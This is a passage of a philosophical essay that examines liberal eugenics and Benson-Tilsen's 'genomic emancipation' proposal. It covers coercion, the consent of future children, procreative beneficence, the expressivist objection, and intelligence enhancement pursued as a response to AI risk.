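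| Using someone's DNA without consent | Cloning a stranger | The owner of the DNA |
| Choices by parents with no capacity to judge | Parents with a very severe cognitive disability | The child |
| Making a child permanently unable to communicate its state of mind | A child too obedient to complain | The child |

He says he knows almost nothing about law and expects the list to change. An exception permits a restriction but does not require one, and in many cases he would rather wait to see whether anyone makes the choice. One reader found this incoherent, arguing that any choice bad enough to lose protection is bad enough to ban.

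Some of the exceptions come uncomfortably close to the old movement's concerns. The exception for harm to others would require officials to decide that certain kinds of people are too dangerous to create. That may be reasonable for a likely psychopath, but it is still a judgement about who should be born, made for the benefit of society. The exception for incapable parents recalls the officials' mistake about Carrie Buck. Benson-Tilsen sees this danger, so he would demand a very high standard of proof and would prefer to let the parents' carers choose. He also insists that such parents keep their right to have children.

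### Whether force was the only wrong

The worst of what eugenicists did involved force, but they did not always rely on it. Veit and colleagues note that some eugenicists always rejected any role for the state, and that others wanted it only to inform or subsidise parents. Agar describes early eugenicists who disliked the idea of barring the "unfit" from having children and hoped instead to encourage women to choose husbands with the right mixture of morals, intellect and physique, so that free choices would carry out a central plan. Singapore's rewards for graduate mothers and Robert Graham's sperm bank belong to the same tradition, so any objection to them must rest on something other than force.

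Some offers are also hard to tell apart from force. The Stanford encyclopedia mentions American judges and states that offered women probation or continued welfare payments on the condition that they use long-term contraception, such as the implant Norplant. A woman who refused might lose her liberty or her income.

Suppose Virginia's officials had persuaded Carrie Buck to be sterilised instead of forcing her. They might have told her that her children would be feeble-minded and a burden on everyone, and she might have believed them and agreed. That would have been a lesser wrong, because she could have refused. But they would still have treated her as inferior, on worthless evidence, and used her trust to stop her having children.

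Most people also accept some coercion that serves a eugenic purpose. Many countries forbid cousins to marry because their children are more likely to have a disorder, a reason that Veit and colleagues call transparently eugenic. Yet hardly anyone considers these laws comparable to *Buck v. Bell*.

The first premise is therefore too strong. A more plausible premise is that force was the gravest wrong in eugenics. Benson-Tilsen could accept this, even though he denies that coercion was the essence of eugenics. With this weaker premise, the defence shows that voluntary enhancement avoids the gravest wrong, but it does not answer critics like Denbow, who object to ranking people by intelligence whether or not anybody is forced.

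### How voluntary schemes become compulsory

The second premise is true of the current proposals, and Benson-Tilsen gives his strongest protection to the right to refuse. But it is unclear whether this would last.

In Scott Alexander's dialogue *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, Beroe defends voluntary eugenics by comparing it to Islam, which people may practise even though Osama bin Laden did evil in its name. Adraste replies that Galton also asked for voluntary and scientifically reasonable measures, but people "listened to him, nodded along", and then did something coercive and horrifying. She adds that there is no reason to attempt eugenics if it offers little benefit, and that if it offers a great deal, people will be tempted to go beyond subsidies and sperm banks to faster methods.

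Galton's wish for "stern compulsion" shows that Adraste has the history partly wrong. But this may strengthen her warning, since nobody had to corrupt his idea to make it coercive.

Beroe answers that almost any good idea would be bad if a government imposed it violently. Her example is Paul Ehrlich, an environmentalist whose 1968 book, *The Population Bomb*, defended the sterilisation of Indian men with three or more children as "coercion in a good cause". India later sterilised millions of people, and Alexander writes that the World Bank had made its help conditional on more sterilisations. Yet nobody concludes that saving whales is the first step towards sterilising Indians. Beroe argues that people can keep the good ideas of environmentalists without the bad ones, and that they can do the same with eugenics.

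Adraste finds this persuasive but wants to keep some slippery-slope arguments, such as the one against giving absolute power to a nice-seeming dictator. Beroe accepts that past atrocities should make people wary of whole categories of action, but says they should rarely be a reason to restrict speech, belief or opinion, because a society that bans discussion cannot correct its mistakes. Alexander says he agrees with this part of the dialogue. It is a good defence of discussing embryo selection, but it leaves open whether anyone should promote the practice.

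A third character, Coria, appears in a footnote and makes Beroe's position even harder to defend. Coria argues that Ehrlich did nothing wrong given what he believed, because governments may override people's rights in an emergency and Ehrlich had good reason to expect a population explosion that would end the world. Alexander rejects Coria's conclusion but admits he finds it hard to say where such powers should stop.

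Supporters of the enhancement-first proposal also believe they are facing the end of the world. None of them argues as Coria does, and a government that shared their fear would do better to stop AI companies than to conscript parents. But someone who came to believe humanity's survival depended on certain children being born would have a stronger motive for compulsion than Galton had.

The comparison with upbringing could also be used to justify compulsion. Liberal eugenicists say that improving a child's genes is like providing schooling or medicine. But states make children go to school, and they can prosecute parents who refuse life-saving treatment for a child. If editing an embryo became as safe and ordinary as vaccination, people might well ask why parents should be free to decline it. Justice Holmes defended compulsory sterilisation by comparing it to compulsory vaccination.

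Benson-Tilsen expects that once germline engineering is common and safe, many people will find it abhorrent to have a child with a serious disease that the parents could have prevented. He wants the law to protect such parents anyway, especially those with religious objections to destroying embryos. He hesitates over one case, a child who might suffer all its life and never be able to tell anyone. He calls compulsory alteration extreme and dangerous, but also finds it unthinkable to create such a child. He says he does not know what to think, though he leans towards making no exception. His candour is admirable, but his hesitation shows that someone strongly opposed to state compulsion can feel drawn to it before the technology exists.

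### Pressure without force

Parents can lose much of their freedom without any change in the law. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of height. A tall son may be more successful than his rivals, but if all parents choose tall sons, nobody gains an advantage and everyone is less healthy. Each couple may dislike the competition but be afraid to drop out. The same could happen with intelligence, although a cleverer population would at least gain something that a taller one would not.

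Prejudice also gives loving parents a reason to conform. Agar points out that people who escape prejudice have more opportunities, so parents who care only about their child's welfare may choose against homosexuality or some other trait that their neighbours despise. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, he would forbid the similar practice of selecting for lighter skin, because it would reinforce the racism that makes it tempting.

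Institutions, including the state, could also apply pressure. An insurer might charge more to cover a child whose parents had declined a cheap test. Clinics earn money from the tests they offer, and some scholars think genetic counsellors cannot be truly neutral even when they try. Savulescu and the philosopher Guy Kahane argue that parents have a moral obligation to select the child with the best prospects. They would not make this a legal duty, but on their view the state might encourage it with campaigns like those against smoking, and other people would be right to disapprove of parents who did not comply. The philosopher Robert Sparrow replies that such campaigns would be a form of state control over reproduction, and therefore much closer to the old eugenics than liberal defenders of selection admit.

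Benson-Tilsen's principle offers little help here, because he means it to protect parents strongly against the state but only weakly against social pressure and professional rules. He thinks the Savulescu principle is true but would keep it out of the law. He also says that social disapproval of parents who choose very tall sons might be right. One of his readers suggested that everyone should have a right to keep secret which parts of their genome were chosen. Benson-Tilsen liked the idea but was unsure how it would work in a lawsuit or a criminal investigation. Secrecy would protect a family from its neighbours but not from competition, because parents would still know what others were probably doing.

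Calling all of this coercion would be misleading, since parents also feel pressure to move near a good school and nobody says the state has forced them to. But many separate decisions made under the same pressure could make a population as uniform as a government programme would. Agar discusses a proposal by Peter Singer and Deane Wells for a public body that would watch for such patterns and intervene. That body would protect variety by restricting parents' choices, so officials would again be influencing who is born. Liberal eugenicists have to accept either some of that influence or whatever the pressure produces.

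### The child who was never asked

The most obvious gap in the defence is that the person whose genes change does not make the choice. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas based an objection on this in *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, part of his book *The Future of Human Nature*.

Habermas accepts interventions that prevent disease, because doctors can reasonably assume that the future patient would agree. Parents who select traits because they happen to like them cannot assume this. In his view, they are treating the embryo as a thing to make, and the child will later meet their intentions as a "one-sided and unchallengeable expectation". The child cannot contest a genetic choice in the way children can argue with a parent who nags them about the piano.

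He worries that knowing someone designed you might make it harder to feel that your life and body are your own. He does not assume that genes fix a person's life. He admits that his concern is speculative, and wonders whether people might get used to the knowledge and shrug it off with "so what?"

The usual reply is that no child consents to its genes, so if lack of consent made a conception wrong, every conception would be wrong. A child conceived in the ordinary way gets a random mixture of its parents' genes, which may include a predisposition to cancer or depression.

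That is correct, but Habermas's objection does not depend on getting the embryo's permission. Genes left to chance reflect no one's plans for the child, whereas parents who paid to have a mathematically gifted child may be disappointed. Consent matters most when one person's purposes shape another person's life, so parents need to justify choosing a child's genes even though no one has to justify bad luck.

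Fenton (2006), in *Liberal Eugenics and Human Nature*, answers Habermas more directly. She argues that parents have always had great power over their children, that people manage to treat each other as moral equals despite many such inequalities, and that a modified child who can say no can still confront its parents. McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, also concludes that Habermas's objections fail, but tries to explain why they appeal to so many people.

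The case of Tom, the sperm-bank child, gives some support to both sides. His mother thought his genes were too good for wrestling school, which is the kind of expectation Habermas feared. But she told him so, so he could at least argue with her.

Other defenders of liberal eugenics say that designing a child is no worse than sending it to piano lessons. The Stanford encyclopedia cites a good reply from the bioethicist Erik Malmqvist, who says that education takes years and that parent and child respond to each other throughout. Agar similarly says that a child's dislike of a lesson can guide its parents, whereas a genetic engineer has to act before the child has shown any preferences. He concludes that parents should choose only improvements useful in any life. Habermas has a similar reason for allowing changes such as a stronger immune system, so the two disagree less than their conclusions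 suggest.

Most people would probably accept a modest increase in intelligence, but it is harder to say whether a child would agree to a much larger one. Agar doubts that an IQ of 160 is obviously better for a child than a more moderate one, because a child of moderate intelligence may have an easier social life. Benson-Tilsen's target is about 205, and nobody is at that level, so we cannot ask such a person whether they would have agreed to it.

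Benson-Tilsen relies on what the children will say later to reveal mistakes. If many people with a chosen trait report that they would rather not have it, parents, clinics and governments can learn from them. He would let a state ban changes that stop a child from communicating, because that child could not report a mistake. This approach is sensible, but the first children have to live with the mistakes. Their testimony may also be biased. The traits he lists that parents could pass on include being God-fearing, agreeable, and politically conservative or liberal. A child whose parents have made it more likely to share their values is also more likely to approve of their choices.

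Under Benson-Tilsen's proposal, a blind couple could choose to have a blind child. One reader called this child abuse, no different from gouging out a child's eyes. Benson-Tilsen answered that someone blinded in childhood loses a life they were already living, whereas someone blind from birth may be content. The reader replied that he would feel more betrayed by parents who had planned his blindness in cold blood.

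Selecting an embryo complicates this complaint. If the parents had chosen a different embryo, the blind child would never have existed, rather than being born able to see. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It is therefore hard to say that selection harmed the child, and so hard to say what the child's consent would have protected. Editing an existing embryo is different, because the same embryo could have grown into a sighted child. Habermas still objects to selection because he thinks the parents have subjected the embryo to quality control.

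### Adults who volunteer

Most of these problems disappear if a researcher agrees to have her own brain cells edited. She can ask questions, think about the answers and refuse, and her descendants will not inherit the change. A reader told Benson-Tilsen that in such cases the liberty should belong to the person being modified and not to anyone's parents, and he agreed that he had been thinking only of future children.

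The defence is far stronger for adults than for embryos on consent and heredity, but it still has weak points. The first volunteers could not know what hundreds of genetic edits would do to their personalities, and doctors might be unable to reverse the edits. Removing an electrode would be easier. Brain emulation raises a stranger problem, because the copy may remember agreeing to the scan but, unlike the original person, have no way to leave.

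The researcher might also believe that humanity depends on her. Poverty can make an offer too hard to refuse, and fear of extinction could do the same to a conscientious person. Her colleagues, employer and funders may share that fear, and she might lose their respect or her job if she refused.

That does not make her consent worthless. People volunteer for dangerous work out of a sense of duty, and we don't usually think they were coerced. But anyone running such a programme should keep the decision separate from her employment and give her a private way to refuse. Doctors with no stake in the project should explain the risks. It would also help if the organisers did not tell her that humanity's survival depends on her.

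### The counter-charge against bans

Proponents also direct the accusation at governments that ban embryo selection. They say that nobody forces parents to use it, but a ban uses force to control reproduction. Benson-Tilsen expects many people to oppose any state influence over who is born, because it would overlap with eugenics in intention and practice.

The charge is partly right. A ban is coercive, as He Jiankui's prison sentence shows, and anyone who values reproductive freedom should support one only for a good reason. Banning treatment for consenting adults requires an even better reason, because it limits what people may do with their own bodies.

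But a couple barred from editing an embryo can usually still have a child, whereas forced sterilisation left Carrie Buck unable to have another. The comparison is stronger if a law also forbids screening embryos. Two carriers of Tay-Sachs disease would then have to risk having a child who dies young, end an affected pregnancy, use a donor or have no children together.

The reason for the ban also matters. A government that forbids editing because it is dangerous is protecting the child, as it does when it forbids an untested drug. But if it forbade parents to have very clever children because such people would upset society, it would be deciding what kinds of people should exist.

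Proponents cannot object to every restriction, because they want some themselves. Benson-Tilsen has his six exceptions, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to force AI companies to stop. Proponents and critics disagree about which harms are serious enough to justify force.

Benson-Tilsen's best example is a couple who want to raise their child's expected IQ from 85 to 95. The child would still be slightly below average, and the gap between people would shrink. He thinks that stopping the couple would be an oppressive attempt to protect "cognitive privilege". The state would seem to gain little by stopping them if the method were safe. But the example only supports enhancement up to the average, and the children his plan depends on would be seven standard deviations above it.

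## Having children for the sake of humanity: public purposes in private reproduction

A couple who want their child's IQ to be 95 instead of 85 are thinking about the child, but Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations comes from thinking about what humanity needs to survive AI. Eugenicists also wanted more people of a certain kind for everyone's benefit, and he has written at length about what was wrong with that.

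### The Eugenical Maxim

Benson-Tilsen begins *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* by rejecting two easy defences of reprogenetics. Supporters could promise to avoid the coercion of the old eugenics movement, or promise only to encourage births, not prevent them as that movement did. He finds both defences shallow because few eugenicists set out to coerce anyone. They wanted to rid the population of disease, spare society the cost of caring for the sick or bring about a racial utopia, and they accepted force when those goals seemed to require it. Someone who gives up force but keeps the goals may be tempted to use it again.

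He lists 17 such goals, including a population better able to compete with other nations and a substitute for natural selection. He thinks they have a common core, which he calls the Eugenical Maxim. It has three steps:

1. For each future child, there are Good traits and Bad traits to be born with.
2. There will be a great many children, so their traits are extremely important in aggregate.
3. Therefore we should use the available tools, as much as possible, to give children Good traits and not Bad ones.

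Eugenicists disagreed about which traits were Good, whom they were good for, who "we" were and which other moral rules they could override. But Benson-Tilsen thinks every eugenicist would accept some version of the Maxim. He thinks its harm comes from the word "we". People who accept the third step assume that their own class, profession or government department will judge traits correctly and should act on that judgement for everyone.

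He himself wants children to be healthy, kind, wise and highly intelligent, and he even says, with many caveats, that some traits are objectively good. But he thinks a trait can be good without anyone having the authority to impose it. He compares eugenics to an imaginary ideology called "euphemics", whose followers notice that some things people say are good and others bad, and conclude that society needs a Ministry of Truth. One can reject the ministry and still believe that some statements are better than others.

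The analogy is helpful but imperfect, because adults can speak for themselves, but nobody can choose their own genes before birth. Some critics therefore define eugenics as imposing anyone's idea of good traits on anyone, which would include parents choosing for their own child. Benson-Tilsen prefers his narrower definition because he thinks it separates bad policies from good ones more cleanly. That makes the Maxim useful to him, but a critic who objects to parents' choices has no reason to accept his definition.

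### Parents as stewards

His alternative, which he calls "genomic emancipation", holds that society should develop reprogenetics to empower parents to choose on behalf of their future children. He writes that a eugenicist, asked who decides what "good" means, answers "someone", while a supporter of genomic emancipation answers "no one", because each couple decides for their own child.

In a companion essay, *Genomic emancipation*, he describes parents as their children's stewards rather than their owners. They should try to choose what the child would want, and the child should eventually learn what they chose. If children later condemn a particular choice, he thinks society should probably restrict it in most cases.

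Four ideals support the scheme: pluralism about what makes a good life, respect for reproduction as sacred and private, emancipation of the child, and distrust of the state. Benson-Tilsen adds many safeguards to the legal principle of genomic liberty. Genetic counsellors would explain the options without pushing any of them. Clinics would keep parents' decisions secret. They would also let parents choose traits one at a time, since a clinic that sells only a ready-made "health index" has partly chosen for them. Antitrust law might prevent one owner from controlling the market, and scientists would publish their research so that competitors could use it.

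The government could give all parents a voucher for reprogenetics, but not one for avoiding autism. Parents who could not get the service they wanted would get a public hearing. A community such as the Deaf might vote on whether parents may deliberately have a deaf child.

Benson-Tilsen admits that such a vote would conflict with leaving choices to parents. One of his readers found a broader difficulty. If parents compete to have tall sons, the state cannot intervene, counsellors cannot steer them, neighbours should not press them and nobody else knows what they chose. The reader doubted that moral advice alone would stop the competition. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the issue was significant and was dissatisfied with his own suggestions, which included professional rules against extreme height and a referendum that could ban a choice only if about 95% of voters agreed.

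Most of the safeguards are meant to prevent the collective from controlling private choices. Benson-Tilsen writes that people should not pool their goals about reproduction into collective goals "unless absolutely necessary". Changing a whole population takes a large and broad force, and a benefit to millions will seem to outweigh almost any objection from one person. He therefore insists that almost no benefit to society justifies making anyone have certain genes.

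### His own collective goal

The essay never mentions AI, but AI is one of his main reasons for working on the technology. In *FAQ* (2026), he asks whether AGI is coming too soon for reprogenetics to help. He says reprogenetics is probably the best way to raise human intelligence greatly, and that such an increase is among the best ways to lower the risk from AGI. Even *Genomic emancipation* has a passage on the "urgent need for human capacity", which says humanity needs more brilliant people to deal with AGI, political turmoil and climate change.

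This argument closely matches the first two steps of the Maxim. Intelligence is a good trait, and its effects on everyone could hardly be greater if it affects whether everyone survives. The argument differs in the third step, because Benson-Tilsen wants to offer parents the trait for their children and let them refuse it. His plan escapes his own criticism of eugenics only if parents remain free to refuse even when humanity seems to need them to accept.

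Benson-Tilsen is aware of the tension. In the discussion under *New cause area*, a reader told him that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, could raise people's IQs for less than a dollar per point. He replied that his most important reason for preferring advanced biotechnology was that humanity would benefit from having more extremely clever people. But he added that there had to be a "motivational firewall" between this background motivation and his concrete aims, so that nobody could use the benefit to humanity to justify pressuring parents.

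In the post itself, he calls it "fraught" to pursue a controversial technology for such intense and abstract reasons, and says people who do so should ask whether they are doing bad things for supposedly good reasons. He believes reprogenetics would be worth having even if AI posed no danger. If he is right, its supporters could pursue it without doing anything that only the danger from AI would excuse.

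### How far the firewall can hold

One defence of this position is that the benefit to humanity would be a by-product. Parents send their children to school mainly for the children's sake, but the country also gains engineers. *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (2015) observes that many champions of enhancement expect it to benefit both the enhanced person and society. Benson-Tilsen's similar core intuition in *HIA and X-risk part 1* is that empowered people generally use their abilities to help themselves, their families and each other.

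But the by-product might be too small for the plan to work. By his rough estimate, only about 30% of the public support using the technology to increase intelligence. He has met plenty of people who are lukewarm or worse about having a more intelligent child, and says that many mostly want a happy, healthy one. Few of them are likely to choose an IQ of 205. In *FAQ* he hopes that enough parents will want the technology, and that some of the children will also happen to be wise, sane and persistent. If too few parents choose high intelligence, supporters of the firewall have to accept that, which will be hard for anyone who expects everyone to die as a result.

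Another defence is that parents need not share the motives of those who fund reproductive technology. The US military paid for much of the research that led to the internet, but a man who emails photographs to his grandchildren is not serving a military purpose. Similarly, a couple can screen their embryos for heart disease without sharing a donor's concern about AI.

In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, Benson-Tilsen recommends projects for a round of intelligence amplification grants. He says he favours reprogenetics partly because preventing disease is a strong separate justification for it.

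But funders do influence what parents can choose. They might pay for better predictions of IQ before better predictions of depression, and clinics would then have more to offer parents who want a clever child. When Mother Jones asked what would stop billionaire investors from hijacking the technology, Benson-Tilsen said he had not thought about it very much. He suggests under *FAQ* that an independent auditor could help enforce rules against pressuring parents. An auditor who could catch clinics doing that might still miss bias in how research money was allocated.

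People cannot easily see each other's motives, so the firewall is useful only if it rules out certain actions. The table applies the essay's norms to some things a person worried about AI might do.

| Action | Would it help the AI plan? | Do the essay's norms allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fund research on making eggs from stem cells | Yes, the most powerful methods probably need it | Yes, parents could use it for many traits |
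| Improve predictions of IQ and neglect other traits | Yes | Unclear: parents still choose, but from a biased menu |
| Give every couple a voucher for reprogenetics | Perhaps, depending on what they choose | Yes |
| Give vouchers only to couples who select for IQ | Yes | No, the subsidy favours one trait |
| Pay clever couples to have children | Perhaps | No, Benson-Tilsen explicitly opposes it |
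| Tell prospective parents that humanity needs cleverer children | Perhaps | Probably not, if it puts pressure on a private choice |

Real subsidies can be harder to classify. According to Mother Jones, Israel pays for families to have up to two children by IVF with genetic testing, mainly so that fewer children are born with Tay-Sachs disease. This policy resembles the neutral voucher because families can decide what to do with the results, but the government aims to reduce a particular disease.

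Riccardo Zucco, the reader who raised the problem of time, proposed a less neutral scheme, in which a charity would offer free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accepted a moral enhancement, such as greater empathy. He wanted to protect society from clever people with bad intentions, and acknowledged that somebody would have to define moral improvement. His worry is sensible, but the charity would decide which traits the children of poorer parents should have.

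### Using a child as a means

A child conceived to solve alignment seems to be a tool for other people's purposes. Immanuel Kant held that we should never treat a person merely as a means, but this allows treating someone as a means if we also treat them as an end. Parents have always had children for mixed reasons, including companionship, an heir and help on the farm.

A well-known case is Adam Nash, born in Colorado in 2000. His parents had doctors choose him as an embryo partly so that blood from his umbilical cord could treat his sister Molly, who had a fatal blood disease. This did Adam no harm, and his part was over within weeks. A child meant to solve AI alignment would have to do it as an adult, and might spend most of her working life on it.

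Benson-Tilsen has taken the general worry seriously for years. In *Downside risks of genomic selection* (2022), posted as tsvibt, he lists "objectification" among the intuitions against choosing genomes and says such intuitions almost always have something real behind them. *Genomic emancipation* responds to the philosopher Michael Sandel, who argues that selecting children's traits makes parents less willing to accept whoever arrives. Benson-Tilsen answers that the child is not a product, that her life is not about the traits her parents paid for, and that parents do not really want their children to follow a specific plan, such as becoming a tax attorney.

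In the discussion under the essay, a reader worried about parents selecting their children's values, including whether a child likes mathematics. Benson-Tilsen agreed that parents should not micromanage a future child's preferences, and said that researchers probably should not work on making this possible. So he would let parents select for the ability to do alignment research, but not for the desire to do it.

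This is a good answer for a couple who would be just as happy if their daughter became a dancer, but the plan's supporters would be disappointed if every enhanced child did. They can leave each child free only if there are enough clever children for some to choose alignment anyway, and *FAQ* relies on large numbers in much this way. A plan that requires less of each child depends more on how many clever children are born. That gives it a goal for the population, which is what Benson-Tilsen warned against.

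The children would also find out why donors had paid for the technology. Benson-Tilsen wants them to know which genes their parents chose, and they could easily read the donors' reasons. Habermas worried about parents' expectations, but these children might also face those of strangers who were counting on them to save the world. A girl who would rather study medieval music than work on AI alignment might feel guilty for the rest of her life.

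Benson-Tilsen sometimes encourages a similar sense of duty. In a comment under *FAQ*, he says he does not mind if his life largely serves future children, and he hopes many children will feel the same way. He imagines a 15-year-old with a modest enhancement working as a camp counsellor for 6-year-olds with much stronger ones. This already gives the 15-year-old a role in the plan, though the picture is friendly and older children often look after younger ones.

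Another participant in that discussion suggested that more births might delay AGI, because parents are busy and worry more about risks to their children.

Parents do not necessarily wrong a child by hoping she will be useful. If they love her whatever she does, and her abilities help her pursue her own aims, they are not treating her merely as a means. The objection is much stronger against an organisation that recruits couples to have children who will be useful, educates the children for that role, or measures its success by how many become alignment researchers.

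### Worrying about who has children

Other people interested in enhancement have an older collective worry, that the wrong people are having children. In "Defending Eugenics", which Mother Jones quotes, Jonathan Anomaly feared that successful, well-educated women were harming the gene pool by "substituting cats for kids". He was troubled that Westerners with higher IQs, more education and larger incomes had relatively few children. Anomaly is now communications director of Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection.

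Malcolm Collins, a former venture capitalist, campaigns for higher birth rates with his wife, Simone. He is unhappy that the people he considers most brilliant put their careers before having children. In a 2024 episode of their podcast, he predicted that "the dumb ones" would become a growing share of the population and would elect and build bureaucracies that hinder geniuses.

The plan to produce more alignment researchers by enhancing intelligence gives nobody a reason to regret a less intelligent couple having a baby, because the birth does not reduce the number of researchers. The plan needs some people whose intelligence is far above the present range, and average intelligence matters much less for solving alignment. Its supporters would also try to change which children a couple can have instead of which couples have children.

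Benson-Tilsen says that everyone, including people with genetic diseases, should have as many children as they want. He opposes paying particular kinds of people to have children or not to have them. He lists the fear that the wrong sort of people are outbreeding the right sort as one of the zero-sum beliefs that contributed to the abuses of eugenics.

But Collins has both concerns. He thinks humans must become much more intelligent or AI will destroy them, and he and Simone were early investors in Bootstrap Bio, Denecke and Korpan's company. He also fears that too few smart people will be left to save everyone. If he is right, a less intelligent couple's decision to have a large family is a small threat to human survival, so AI risk makes the old complaint about such families sound much more urgent.

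Collins says that caring about the genes of future populations is not eugenics, though he calls it "spicy territory". He does not say that any race is inherently smarter, but he ranks people by intelligence and thinks the ranking matters to everyone, which commits him to most of the Maxim.

Elon Musk has linked having children to the end of the world even more directly. According to a text message that the *Wall Street Journal* reviewed, he told the mother of one of his children that they would need surrogates to reach "legion-level" before the apocalypse. He has at least 14 children.

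The point about funders' motives also applies to Herasight. A couple can use the company to avoid a hereditary disease without sharing Anomaly's opinions about women and cats. He told Mother Jones that some customers don't care about IQ at all and others care a lot. But a parent choosing among embryos might reasonably want to know what the person describing the product thinks the gene pool needs.

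### The emergency and the time it allows

Benson-Tilsen objects to collective goals for reproduction "unless absolutely necessary", so a supporter could argue that preventing human extinction is necessary enough. He does not make this argument, and his essay contains a warning against it. Some eugenicists thought the whole future of their country or the world was at stake, and he writes that this sense of urgency could make people disregard liberal principles and compassion.

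Emergencies can be real, however, and most people accept conscription in some wars. But an emergency measure has to work in time, and enhanced babies would have to grow up before they could help. In *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics will be "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. Pressuring parents would then achieve almost nothing. If a halt to AI lasts several decades, there should be time to develop the technology and let parents decide for themselves.

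He replies, reasonably, that nobody knows when AGI will come. If each year that begins without AGI has a 5% chance of bringing it, the chance of getting through 40 years without it is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%, and the chance for 50 years is about 8%. If faster work on enhancement made humanity safe after 40 years instead of 50, the risk of extinction would fall by the difference, about 5 percentage points. With a 10% chance each year, the benefit would be about 1 percentage point, which he still considers very valuable.

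The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that enhancement is certain to make humanity safe. If the chance of that is one in four, the benefits shrink to about 1.3 and 0.2 percentage points. On the same assumptions about AGI, there is about a 64% chance in the first case, and 88% in the second, that it will arrive before a baby born today turns 20. Benson-Tilsen uses these figures only as illustrations, and his own forecast is more hopeful. Mother Jones reported that he puts the odds of an AGI turning against humanity by 2050 at around 20%.

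Benson-Tilsen expects more time partly because AI systems have mostly copied skills from human data and are much worse than people at producing good new concepts. A reader argued under *FAQ* that training by trial and reward can give an AI skills that even the people who set its tasks lack. His view has also become harder to defend because AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics.

Nobody can check a proposed solution to alignment the way a computer can check a mathematical proof. That is a reason to want trustworthy human researchers, but it does not extend the time available for children to grow up and become researchers.

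Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen expects it to take decades too. Nobody knows how to make an adult much more intelligent, and each experiment might take a year to produce a result. He says he would probably leave reprogenetics to work on enhancing adults if someone funded a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

The plan to enhance children therefore depends on a long halt to AI. Benson-Tilsen calls a pause a top priority, but compares a pause without a long-term solution to bailing out a leaking boat without repairing the hull. He argues that if enhancement is the only long-term solution, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

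This is a good reason to do the research during a pause. But if governments kept AI under control for 40 years, they would also show that ordinary people can manage the danger for a long time, and the need for geniuses would seem less urgent.

Parents who choose a child's genes cannot know which future she will grow up in. Somebody might solve alignment while she is at school, or a halt to AI development might last her whole life. Humanity would then no longer need her for the planners' purpose, and her parents could justify their choice only by what it had done for her.

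## Good traits and the standing of people who lack them

Parents who justify choosing a trait by saying it benefited their daughter have to believe the trait is good for her. Many people lack that trait, and some critics think the choice ranks those people too.

### The child with the best life

In 2001 Julian Savulescu proposed a principle for such choices, which he called procreative beneficence. He argued that couples, and people having a child alone, "should select the child, of the possible children they could have ...". He meant the principle to cover intelligence as well as disease.

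In a later version, *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, Savulescu and Kahane (2009) write more cautiously that couples have "a significant moral reason" to choose the child likely to enjoy the most well-being. They also redefine disability as whatever makes a particular person's life go worse in their circumstances. By this definition, a poor memory could be a disability even if most people had one, and deafness might not be one in a town where everyone used sign language.

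Robert Sparrow, a longtime critic of the principle, objects in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics* (2007) that "should" has two meanings here. A doctor who tells a smoker she should stop may mean only that stopping is the way to avoid cancer, which won't persuade someone who prefers cigarettes to a long life. Or the doctor may mean that smoking is morally wrong.

If Savulescu is only giving advice, parents can reasonably prefer something else, such as leaving it to chance. If he is describing a duty, parents who ignore it do wrong, yet he defends the right of Deaf parents to choose a deaf child and, according to Sparrow, never says that they would be acting wrongly. Such a duty would also be far stricter than anything people now expect of parents. Even very good parents do not spend all their spare money on a child's education, or teach the child English, Mandarin, Hindi and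 Spanish.

Sparrow makes a more serious charge in *A Not-So-New Eugenics* (2011), which also criticises the philosopher John Harris. To find the child with the best life, parents have to rank possible lives by their well-being. Two genomes will hardly ever offer exactly the same prospects in the same surroundings, so one will nearly always be better, and every couple in those surroundings ought to want it. The principle also doesn't explain why parents should limit themselves to their own embryos. If a clinic had a spare embryo with better prospects than any of theirs, they ought to use it. In the extreme case, all parents ought to want genetically identical children.

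Prejudice would help determine which child was best. Agar worried that loving parents might give in to prejudice, but Sparrow thinks they would have to under Savulescu's principle. Sparrow concludes that in most of Europe, North America and Australia, parents following the principle should choose tall white boys, probably with blond hair and blue eyes. He grants that the motives differ from those of the old eugenicists, but the resulting population would look much like the one they wanted.

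Savulescu answers that people should respond to injustice by changing society, not their children's genes. Sparrow thinks this is risky, because parents who give up an advantage their child could have had to make society fairer put a social goal above the child's welfare, as the old eugenicists did. Parents could also aim for a child whose prospects are merely good enough. But the only plausible standard Sparrow can find for "good enough" is normal human capacities, and anyone who supports enhancement has already decided to go beyond those.

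The pressure towards a single kind of child is probably weaker than Sparrow suggests. A family is part of a child's surroundings, so the best child for two musicians might not be the best for two farmers. Some traits, like height, also become less valuable when everyone has them. And it is doubtful whether anyone can rank a contented nun's life against a jazz drummer's, though Savulescu can hardly make this argument, because his principle depends on such rankings.

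The point about prejudice still holds despite these doubts, because prejudice gives nearly every family in a society the same incentive. The principle also creates a problem for Benson-Tilsen, who accepts it as a moral truth but wants parents to choose many different things. If the principle is true, parents who knowingly choose a child with slightly worse prospects are using their legal freedom to do something wrong.

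### The expressivist objection

Disability scholars have also raised the expressivist objection, which holds that selecting against a trait expresses a demeaning judgement about people already living with it. The philosopher Susan Wendell, quoted in *Hostile environments?*, an article on Down's syndrome and genetic screening, described the message as "we do not want any more like you". In *Genes, identity, and the “expressivist critique”* (2008), Sparrow distinguishes two messages that people with disabilities may hear. One is that it would have been better if they had never been born, and the other is that people without disabilities are superior to them.

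The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, gave one of the most careful versions of the objection in *Disability Equality and Prenatal Testing* (2003). She strongly supported abortion rights and did not regard a couple's decision as a message to anyone, but she objected to how researchers, doctors and governments promoted testing. She cited a study by Abby Lippman and Benjamin Wilfond of what genetic counsellors told families about Down syndrome and cystic fibrosis. Parents who already had an affected child heard about education, play and relationships, while prospective parents heard mostly about medical complications and how different the child would be.

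Asch also objected to judging a whole future person by one characteristic. *Is selecting better than modifying?* quotes the same objection from a 1999 report by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, that "a single trait stands in for the whole". A couple may look forward to a baby until they learn one fact about it, and then not want to find out the rest.

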